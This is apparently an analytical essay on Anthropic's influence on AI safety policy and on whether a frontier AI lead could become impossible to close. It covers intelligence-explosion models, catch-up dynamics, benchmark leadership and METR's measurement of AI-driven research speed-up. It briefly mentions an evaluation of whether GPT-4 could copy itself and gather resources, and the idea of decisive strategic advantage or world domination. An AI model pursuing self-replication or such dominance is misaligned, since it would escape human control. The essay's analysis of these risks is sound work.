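Builders helped in a way that outsiders could not, because once several leading companies had a framework, none of them could plausibly tell legislators that writing one was impossible. But Anthropic was one influence among several. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for advice. In June 2025, a month before Anthropic's proposal, their report recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. The campaign group Encode was an official sponsor of the bill that became law. The law mostly requires what careful companies were already doing, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic could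 persuade a government to impose burdensome rules.

Anthropic has had less success in Washington. In its February 2026 review, it conceded that government action on AI safety had been slow and that the subject had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. Its relations with the federal government broke down that same month.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, because this would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", meaning a danger to national security, under two different laws. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic on one designation, finding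 that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

Anthropic could refuse only because it had something the Pentagon wanted. A university laboratory that objected to autonomous weapons could have published an open letter. But the government could buy models from other developers, and it chose to punish Anthropic rather than accept its terms. According to an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority of the appeals judges accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Control over a model gives its developer a say in how others use it, but here the court accepted that control as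 grounds for excluding the company.

Anthropic had more success with its voluntary policy in 2023 than with the federal government in 2026, even though it was much closer to the frontier by then. The comparison is rough because the requests and the politicians were very different. Still, it suggests that a better model is more likely to get a company attention than agreement.

### Do customers and staff reward safety?

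Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A company automating its customer support, for example, wants a model that follows instructions and does not make up refund policies. In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic hoped to show that alignment research also makes models more valuable, which would give other developers a reason to invest in that research. Its example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to guide its training. The method began as safety research and turned out to make models more useful.

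A customer has much less reason to pay for protection against biological weapons, because the benefit goes to the public while the customer has to put up with blocked requests. Karnofsky recounts that some of Anthropic's customers asked for exemptions from the classifiers. A company can also lose its place in the market by being cautious. Amodei said in his 2025 talk that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety, and that this had "real commercial consequences". ChatGPT came out during the delay. Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Some customers may admire the company's stand, but Anthropic thought the risk real enough to include in its prospectus, which is a legal document.

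The argument about staff is more promising, because few people can train frontier models and those who can have their choice of employer. Anthropic exists because a group of them left OpenAI. At Bletchley Park, Amodei said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months, that a co-founder had spent half, and that this sent employees a meaningful signal. In a 2025 interview reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he argued that people who work for an insincere leader are "just contributing to something bad". A researcher who agrees can leave more easily if another company offers similar computers and pay, which an evaluator or a university cannot easily do.

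It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has changed other companies. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the October 2023 announcement of its new safety team, advertised for recruits and launched a contest to find more, with $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten winners. OpenAI clearly thought that safety work would attract good people, but it may have reached that view without Anthropic's influence.

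### How much can outsiders do?

The frameworks are Anthropic's best example of influence, but METR, which builds no frontier models, came up with them. METR could pitch the idea to every company at once. It later compared the resulting policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A later version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to METR's work alongside Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework and the British government's paper. RAND has had a similar reach. Google DeepMind defined most of its security levels by comparing them with RAND's, and Anthropic uses the same scale in its recommendations.

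Evaluators can also get access to frontier models without owning any. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let METR's parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The researchers found that early versions were ineffective at doing this. However, they needed OpenAI's permission to run the tests, just as the outside research on Claude needed Anthropic's.

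Academics and campaigners depend less on permission when they work through legislation, as they did in California. They can also propose rules that no company would volunteer for, including limits on development itself, and unlike developers, they have no product to protect. When Amodei argued for tighter regulation in 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia, which opposes him on export controls and open-weight models, accused Anthropic of "lobbying for regulatory capture", meaning seeking rules that would favour it over competitors. Anthropic answered that Amodei had advocated a transparency standard that would bind Anthropic as well. That answer is fair, but a professor proposing the same standard would not have faced the accusation.

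Outsiders therefore seem at least as good as a frontier developer at inventing safety practices and getting them into law. A developer is better placed to prove that a practice is affordable, offer safety researchers another place to work, and refuse to sell. For the first two, it has to compete seriously with the leaders but doesn't have to beat them. Refusing to sell is the only one of these forms of influence that clearly grows with a lead, because a refusal hurts a buyer more when no rival has anything as good. In the Pentagon's case, a rival did have something as good.

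### What the company adds to the race

A new competitor's influence over safety has to be weighed against the harm it can do, most directly by speeding up development. When one company releases a better model, the others have reason to raise more money, train sooner and test less. Amodei recognised this problem when he explained the delay of the first Claude, saying the company was not sure it wanted to be the one to "kick off a race". A strong competitor can make powerful AI arrive earlier even if the constitution's premise that it is coming regardless is correct.

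A careful company can also make building frontier AI look more respectable. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic offered investors shares while warning them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A politician or engineer could reasonably conclude that the work is acceptable if even the people most worried about it are doing it. Amodei encouraged that conclusion in one respect when he called the claim that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense" in the 2025 interview. No one knows how many people this has swayed, and the prospectus may have alarmed as many as it reassured.

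The company may also come to depend on the AI development it set out to restrain. Matuschak objected that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a promise to resist them needed a much longer justification than the company had given. Anthropic's constitution describes commercial success as central to its mission. A company that thinks this way can justify almost any competitive step by the influence it will bring, and will find it hard to support a rule that cuts off its revenue.

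The record is mixed. Anthropic gave up government business over surveillance and weapons, and it asked for a law that would bind itself. But that law, proposed in 2025, covered disclosure and did not limit how fast anyone could build. Williams and Freund largely accept the company's reasons for revising its policy. They argue, however, that if no developer can realistically be careful alone, Anthropic ought to push harder for strong regulation than it has, though they grant that the political climate makes this difficult.

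Anthropic replies that other companies will build frontier AI anyway. Askell and colleagues therefore think it is better to take part and try to improve the outcome than to abstain, though they concede that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Karnofsky, who gives his own views and not the company's, adds that it is not good for responsible developers to slow down alone when others won't. He judges a safety policy by whether it lowers the risk somewhat, even if not enough.

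This reply was strongest when Anthropic was small. In 2021 OpenAI and Google were already building large models, and one more start-up would hardly have changed their plans, but Anthropic also had hardly any influence then. Rivals take a company's safeguards seriously when it is commercially important, but its importance also makes them hurry to match its models, so Anthropic could not have much of one effect without the other. Whether the bet has worked depends on which effect was larger, and nobody has measured either. The traceable results are a set of published frameworks, some classifiers and a few transparency laws. These are useful enough to justify bringing powerful AI forward by a week, but probably not by a year.

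### Why a race to the top needs rivals

A company can lead by example only while it has competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reason to pay attention to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because they were training similar models and expected to continue. A company that has stopped building frontier models has no dangerous new model to apply such a framework to, and one that is hopelessly behind is more likely to cut safeguards to catch up than to copy an expensive precaution from the leader.

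If the forecast in Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck came true, the race to the top would shrink to the few companies in the leading group, and if one of them pulled away from the rest, there would hardly be a race. The leader would, however, have room to be careful without being overtaken. Karnofsky thinks it at least possible that a few developers far ahead of all others could slow AI down somewhat, and under the 2026 policy Anthropic would adopt some of the stronger safeguards alone if it had a clear lead. But safety would then depend on how the leader used its advantage, with little competition to push it towards being careful.

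## How could a lead in AI become impossible to close?

The lines that TechCrunch quoted from Anthropic's deck do not explain why being ahead in 2026 would help a company stay ahead. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* adds, from the same report, that Anthropic planned a model tentatively called "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. Most start-ups could not raise that much, but Google or Microsoft could afford it, so the cost alone would not keep rivals away for good. A lasting lead needs a feedback loop, in which an advantage in one round of training gives the company a larger one in the next. The loop could work through money or through the research itself.

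### Revenue that pays for the next model

A company with the best model attracts more customers and can charge them more. It spends the income on chips, and investors who see the income add their own money. With more chips than its rivals, it trains a better model, which attracts still more customers. Success also helps it recruit. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, listed factors that might lengthen a lead, including the leader's appeal to talent and investors, the data it collects from its users, and lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out.

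How far ahead this loop can put a company depends on how its budget compares with its rivals'. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows fourfold each year, roughly as Anthropic expected in 2023, and two companies use their compute equally well. A rival with half the leader's compute will reach the leader's present level in six months, because compute that quadruples in a year doubles in half a year. A rival with a quarter as much is a year behind, and one with a sixteenth is two years behind. These lags stay the same as long as both budgets grow at the same rate, and the loop lengthens them only if the leader's spending keeps growing faster than the rival's.

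That may happen to a start-up that depends on its AI revenue, but a company like Google can pay for AI out of its other businesses. The leader also takes a risk in each cycle, because it must commit to buying compute before it knows how much revenue the next model will earn. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports Amodei's warning that a company whose growth forecasts are off by just a year could go bankrupt. Still, very few companies may end up controlling most compute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed the prospect of two laboratories soon controlling most of the world's supply.

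In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) simulated similar loops between two economic blocs over 20 years. Each run used random values for how quickly technology spreads, how much a bloc learns from using AI and how much of its income it spends on hardware. Of the roughly 4,000 runs, about a fifth ended with the follower catching up, and about half ended with the leader at least 100 times richer than the follower. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, leaving the leader about 30% richer on average.

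Nearly all of the extreme outcomes, 1,942 out of 2,024, came from runs in which a technological lead directly helped the leader extend it. The ranges Sytsma chose made such runs common, at about five in every eight, but roughly three-quarters of them ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the runs in which the leader had to rely on reinvestment and learning from use. These shares are not real-world probabilities, and the runs modeled blocs rather than companies, whose staff can leave for a nearby competitor. Still, the contrast suggests that the commercial loop alone is a weak basis for a permanent lead, and that much depends on whether AI can speed up its own development.

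### AI that builds its successor

Anthropic already expected AI to speed up AI research when it wrote its March 2023 essay, a month before the press reported on its investor pitch deck. It saw the beginnings of this in models that helped its researchers write code and in Constitutional AI, a training method that replaces some human feedback with a model's own judgments.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do part of the work of building more capable successors, which then do more of the work on the next generation. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. METR noted in July 2026 that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no humans.

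By the looser definition, it has begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. With only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1% of research and development work there in March 2026 and 26% in August. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

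Chan and colleagues focus mainly on what would happen if AI took over the rest of this work. Once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies now employ. These AI researchers would look for better training methods and more efficient code, and each improvement would let the same chips run more researchers, or better ones. Because this doesn't require building a factory first, years of progress could take months or less. Chan and colleagues call this a software-driven intelligence explosion.

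The loop might also fizzle out, since ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with a common way of modelling this contest:

rate of progress = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>

Here *A* is AI capability, *k* is a constant and *r* is how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if it is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

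Chan and colleagues use a related measure with the same turning point. They cite historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If the value stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would advance ten times faster within about 18 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates separate returns for running AI more cheaply and for making it more capable. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both meet the conditions for an explosion, but the intervals are wide enough that the data are also compatible with a feedback loop that dies away.

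A shortage of compute could slow the loop down, because researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

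The other obstacle is time, because a frontier training run can take three months or more. Ord shows that progress can shoot up towards infinity, as it does in the simplest equations, only if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks towards zero. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, capability may still grow very fast, with larger jumps from one model to the next. METR concludes that no single obstacle is enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

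### Months behind and ability behind

Rapid progress alone does not make a leader impossible to catch, because the follower's progress can speed up too. Whether a lead grows also depends on whether one measures the time lag or the capability gap. The time lag is how many months after the leader a follower reaches the same capability, and the capability gap is how much better the leader's best model is than the follower's at a given moment.

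Suppose two companies improve their models at the same speed, with one three months behind the other. Measured in months of progress at this initial speed, the gap in their capabilities is also three. Then the leader's models become good enough to double the speed of its research. Over the next three months, the leader makes six months of progress, while the follower makes three and reaches the level of capability at which the leader's speed doubled. The gap is now six months of progress. The follower's models then double its speed too, and the gap stops growing.

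The capability gap has doubled, but the time lag is still three months, because the follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader. For the lag to grow, the follower has to lack something the leader had when it was at the same level. It might have fewer chips, for instance, so that its models speed up its research by only half. The table shows how the two companies would stand 15 months after the leader's speed doubled:

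| What happens to the follower's research | Capability gap, in months of old progress | Time lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Its speed doubles at the same moment as the leader's | 3 | 1.5 |
| Its speed doubles when it reaches the same level | 6 | 3 |
| It speeds up by only half when it reaches that level | 12 | 6 |
| It never speeds up | 18 | 9 |

In the last two cases, both the gap and the lag keep growing. A leader that wants to become uncatchable therefore has to improve its own research with AI and also prevent its rivals from getting the same benefit later.

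In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that one project could come to dominate the world even if AI progress accelerated gradually. In the later review, he withdrew a key step of the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but if one entered three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead. If most of the acceleration comes from ideas that everyone can use, like a strong wind pushing both cars, the lead in seconds shrinks, as in the first row of the table.

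Even a constant lag can leave a large gap in capability. If AI research ran at ten times its old speed, a three-month lag would equal 30 months of progress at the old speed. For this reason, Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A leader only a few months ahead could use its larger advantage, perhaps to win over a whole market, before its rival has time to respond.

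### What a leader could withhold

Once AI does the research, a developer can add research labour by buying chips. In one of the models Ord describes, research labour equals the compute a developer gives to research multiplied by the efficiency of its AI. A company that can buy more chips than its rivals can therefore do more research as well as larger training runs, so the commercial loop strengthens the research loop. This is the most likely way for a lead in time to grow, because even if two companies had equally good models, the one with more chips would improve its models faster.

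Amodei has made a similar argument about countries. In an essay on export controls, which 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes, he considered a world in which China cannot get millions of chips. He wrote that because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though he was unsure that such a world would last. The argument also depends on a government denying chips to the country that is behind. An American company cannot deny chips to its domestic rivals, although it can buy up much of the supply before they do.

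A company can more easily keep its ideas and best models to itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers that use AI to improve their own AI and share some of their advances with one another. In the model, when developers have strong self-improvement loops and share little, their capabilities gradually diverge because small differences in the strength of those loops add up over successive cycles.

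A leader that sells its best model also gives its rivals a research tool. In a short forum post, Whitfill questioned whether recursive self-improvement would ensure that today's leading developers win. He imagined OpenAI using GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid for the earlier steps. He asked whether OpenAI would have any legal or technical way to prevent this. Others replied that OpenAI might use its best models only internally and sell weaker ones, or limit how much outsiders can run its best models. But someone might still steal the weights.

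The two loops therefore conflict. A company has to sell its best models to earn the revenue that buys more chips, but its rivals can then use and imitate them. It has to hold those models back to keep its research advantage, which means giving up some of the revenue. A leader could avoid this choice if a weaker public model still outsold everything else on the market, but this is easier for a company that is already far ahead.

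### How followers catch up

Followers also learn from the leader without its permission. Researchers publish ideas, and even an unpublished idea becomes easier to find once people can see from a released model what is possible. Employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. A developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one.

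Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of AI competition between countries, combines all such borrowing into one term. Each month the follower advances by

*a* + δ*G*

where *a* is the progress it makes through its own research, *G* is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that borrowing closes in a month. The further behind the follower is, the more it has to copy. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

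(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a follower stays six months behind the leader, with a fifth of its progress coming from its own research and the rest from borrowing. If capability is again counted in months of progress, *G* is 6, *a* is 0.2 and δ is about 0.13. If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less and less left to copy. In Gan's fuller version, research accelerates and the follower also catches up in 12 months, with 81% of its initial progress coming from borrowing. The six and twelve months are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements, and Gan chose the amount of borrowing to fit them.

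Under the same equation, the time lag grows surprisingly little when the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times faster while the follower's own research does not speed up at all. Without borrowing, the lag would grow forever. With borrowing, the capability gap grows to about 73 months of progress at the leader's old speed and then settles, because the follower copies a fixed share of the gap and so copies more as it widens. At the new speed, the leader covers those 73 months of progress in a little over seven months, so the time lag has risen only from six months to about seven. However fast the leader goes, the lag cannot settle above 1/δ, which is 7.5 months in this example. If secrecy halved the rate of borrowing, the limit would be 15 months.

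The assumption behind this result favors followers. Borrowing may not keep up when the leader's models become ten times better in the same period, since people still need time to change jobs, read papers and get new methods to work. A follower with too few chips may be unable to use what it learns. And a follower that only borrows never passes a leader that keeps moving, because it has nothing left to borrow once it draws level. It could stay seven months behind for years, close enough to sell a decent product.

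Other followers already do strong research and need only money to catch up. Investors can supply it even if a follower earns little, as they did for Anthropic. They invest more when the prize is attractive, so a company that convinces the market that the leaders will soon be uncatchable also gives rich outsiders a reason to hurry.

Diminishing returns to compute also help followers. Gan assumes that a developer must quadruple its research compute to double the speed of its research, so a leader would need 16 times its rival's compute to work four times as fast. More efficient training methods also let a latecomer reach a given level of capability with less compute than the first company needed.

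There is some evidence that developers catch up where they are weak. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that 10 out of 12 developers tended to improve more in the categories of ability where they had lagged behind the frontier. Part of this may be chance, since a developer with an unusually bad score in one category will probably do better next time anyway. The gaps between the top model and those ranked 10th, 20th and 50th also narrowed. But a narrower gap to the 10th-ranked model doesn't necessarily mean the companies are closer together, because one company can have several models near the top.

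Whether a lead appears to shrink also depends on the test. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses an earlier result that cheap models eventually converge with expensive ones on several common measures. They converge mainly because those measures have a maximum score. Once the best model scores 98 out of 100, a follower can catch up on the test while the leader moves on to harder problems that the test does not include. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the leader may keep or widen its lead. A shrinking gap in test scores is therefore weak evidence against an uncatchable lead unless the tests are still hard for the leader.

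### A closed group, a single leader or world domination

People can mean different things when they call a lead in AI impossible to close. In the mildest version, a few companies share the market because nobody else can afford to enter. Rising training costs could cause this without recursive self-improvement. Those companies could still overtake one another every few months, and a government or a very rich company might manage to enter.

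A single uncatchable leader is much harder to explain. It would have to pull away from rivals that also have billions of dollars, good researchers and models only slightly worse than its own. Those rivals would get nearly the same boost from AI research a few months later. The leader would need to take a much larger share of the chips, keep its best models and ideas secret, or reach some threshold early enough to do something decisive before its rivals reached it too.

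Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), described a still stronger condition called decisive strategic advantage, in which technological and other advantages are sufficient for their holder "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Sytsma. An uncatchable commercial lead falls well short of this, because a company can be permanently ahead of its competitors and still have to obey courts, pay taxes and depend on a state that could seize its data centres. Kokotajlo pointed out that a company might instead gain control of a government through lobbying and similar means, helped by its technology. He also stressed that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it.

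Sytsma's "decisive economic advantage" lies between the commercial and strategic versions. It describes an economy that pulls ahead so fast that its rival has no realistic way to restore the balance, whether or not the leader can coerce others.

The reported wording of Anthropic's deck best fits a closed group of leaders, because it refers to companies, in the plural, that would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". "Anyone" most naturally means everyone outside the group, including OpenAI or Google if either failed to train one of the best models. This is still a bolder claim than saying the market would be expensive to enter, because it means even a well-funded outsider would fail.

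The sentence does not mention military or political power, so it does not support reading the deck as a plan for a decisive strategic advantage. Just before it, Anthropic reportedly wrote that these models could begin to automate large portions of the economy. That fits the commercial loop, and it also fits the research loop if the models automate AI research. Anthropic had written about the research loop in March and may well have had it in mind, but the published lines are not enough to tell. The research loop would justify the forecast better than the commercial loop would. The commercial loop could keep out a start-up with $100 million, but a company with $100 billion could stay close unless the leaders also had research advantages that it could not buy or copy.

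## Did the leaders of 2025 and 2026 pull out of reach?

Anthropic's 2023 forecast is too vague to score as reported. The quoted lines do not define the best models or specify how many companies would lead or how many later training cycles their lead must last.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most practical measure, because it covers many developers and the release dates of their models are known. By that measure, the leaders are the companies whose models ranked first in 2025 and 2026. If a cycle is a full model generation, it lasts about a year, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The forecast uses the plural "cycles", so for it to hold, the lead should last at least two more, until about the end of 2028. "Anyone" could mean another leader, a company some months behind or a newcomer, and the forecast may be right about some of these and wrong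 about others.

### First place keeps changing hands

OpenAI led at the start of 2025, and the lead has since passed between companies at least seven times. The table shows one record-setting model for each period a company held the lead. The scores come from Epoch AI, though the news site ProPakistani relayed those for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Company | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
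| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 145 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI revises old scores as new results come in, so GPT-5.5 Pro is a point higher here than in May. Some models took the lead by margins too small to mean much. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for o1 (141 to 144) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (143 to 147) overlap, and Fable 5 went ahead by a single point.

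Fable 5 was the first Anthropic model to lead the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, so Anthropic never led in 2025. But it was close behind all along, and it probably makes more sense to treat OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as one leading group. If only the models at the top of the index count as the best of 2025, they belonged to OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic was one company that caught up with them in the next cycle.

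When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it scored five points above the previous record. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, five points is a little over four months of progress. But the top score also rose by 14 points between late April and early November 2026, nearly twice the old rate. At the newer rate, five points is closer to two months of progress.

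By 17 November, Epoch AI rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. OpenAI had been developing its model while Anthropic was developing Fable 5.2, since it could not have done months of work in eight days. The two companies finished at slightly different times, and much of an apparent lead on the index is a difference in release dates.

According to Epoch AI, the longest lead on the index was held by GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, the month before the press reported on the pitch deck. OpenAI had a better claim to an uncatchable lead then than any company has had since, but it still lost that lead. The longest lead since the start of 2025 lasted about seven months, from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro.

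Customers seem to notice these changes. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', while GPT-6 Astra was impressing people. If a company can lose business over a few weak months, its earlier lead did not do much to keep its customers.

The forecast has failed so far if it meant that one company would become uncatchable. But the reported wording suggests a group of companies, which could overtake one another every few months and still be too far ahead for anyone else to catch.

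### The followers are as many months behind, but more points

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of Chinese developers and the lag of open-weight models are nearly the same thing. In 2026, Epoch AI and AISI measured this lag at about four to seven months.

On this evidence, followers are roughly half a year behind, with no clear trend. The lag AISI measured on hacking tasks shrank. The lag Epoch AI measured seems to have grown between spring and autumn, but the spring figure covered general capability, while the autumn figures covered two particular skills at which open-weight models may have been weaker all along.

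The capability gap has changed much more. At the end of May 2026, a company six months behind the leader was about six points behind. In early December, a company six months behind would have had a model about as good as GPT-5.5 Pro or Fable 5, at 160 or 161, when the leaders were at 174, a gap of 13 or 14 points. The same lag in months becomes a larger gap in points when the leaders improve faster, even if no follower slows down.

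Nobody knows whether a point near 170 represents as large an improvement as a point near 150, so the doubling is only a rough measure. It also depends partly on the date chosen, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 each brought a large jump within about two months. A strong open-weight release in early 2027 could reverse much of the increase.

No follower has taken first place, so in the plainest sense none has caught up. This is weak support for the forecast, because most followers in most industries stay followers, and an investor could have expected that without a theory about training cycles. Stronger support would be evidence that catching up has become harder, such as a growing lag, but the measured lag has stayed within a few months. A company half a year behind the best models can also sell to the many customers who do not need the best.

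### What it costs to enter

In 2023 Anthropic thought that Claude-Next, its planned billion-dollar model, would need about 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute, TechCrunch reported.

The leading developers do not publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method starts from the best models of 2023, which cost roughly $100 million to train. If that cost grows by a factor of about 2.8 each year, in line with Anthropic's 2023 projection for compute and with falling chip prices, it reaches about $2.2 billion in 2026.

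A second method estimates the cost from compute. If the compute used in a frontier run grows fourfold each year from 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023, it reaches about 6.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2026. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that run would take about 440 million chip-hours and cost roughly $0.9 billion. Both results rest on assumptions that could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but they suggest that one frontier run costs around one or two billion dollars.

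Plenty of companies and governments could afford that once. Staying at the frontier costs much more, because a developer must also pay for experiments, failed runs, researchers and the chips that serve its customers, and must do so repeatedly. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, against about $800 billion in commitments to buy compute. A newcomer that raised $50 billion, ten times what Anthropic wanted in 2023, would still have less than half of Anthropic's cash.

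Some newcomers have come close. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by 2025 it was selling models that competed with the leaders'. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, were also founded in 2023. But all three started when a frontier model was far cheaper to build, before the period the forecast covers. Inflection AI, by contrast, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build frontier models, and nine months later Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff.

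Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the youngest company in the table of record-holders, so the forecast holds up better for newcomers than for other companies. But high costs alone could explain why no newer company appears there. Amodei himself now expects a few companies to share the market, and high costs are enough to keep the number small without making any lead impossible to close.

### Does writing the code speed up the research?

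Whether the leaders can get further away depends largely on how much their AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic published figures on this in June 2026, which the business news site Quartz reported. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code, and engineers were adding eight times as much code a day to its codebase as two years earlier. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent guessed that AI let them produce about four times as much.

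None of these numbers measures the speed of research. The 80% figure is the share of code that Claude wrote, and it could be that high with no speed-up if engineers spent all the time they saved on checking Claude's work. The eightfold increase is in the volume of code, and models tend to write verbose code, and code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The survey depends on people's impressions of their own work, which can be badly wrong. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

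METR tried to update that experiment, but in February METR (2026) reported that many more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI. Those who took part were probably the ones AI helped least, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. METR also suspected that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour had changed who signed up. It thought developers were likely faster with AI than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

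In July, METR (2026) published one researcher's attempt to work out what eight times more code would mean for a researcher's total output. The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics:

uplift = *M*<sup>β</sup>

Here *M* is how many times more code people produce and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and β at one half, a researcher gets 2.83 times as much done. The gain is well below 8 because choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues have not sped up as much. More code partly makes up for that, for example by letting people try an idea instead of arguing about it.

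The formula assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. If half of it is padding, *M* is really 4 and the uplift is 2. Even an uplift of 2.83 would not make the company's models improve 2.83 times faster, because research also takes compute, and faster researchers still have to wait for chips. If researchers' work and compute mattered equally and compute stayed the same, the same kind of formula would give an overall speed-up of about 1.7. After allowing for the padding, an eightfold increase in code would then make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

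### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better way to find out is to measure how quickly the models improve and then ask why. METR did this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, using about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

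Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

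This is the best public evidence that the loop has begun, but it is fragile. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it covers tasks with clear answers, which may be where AI helps most. Readers cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

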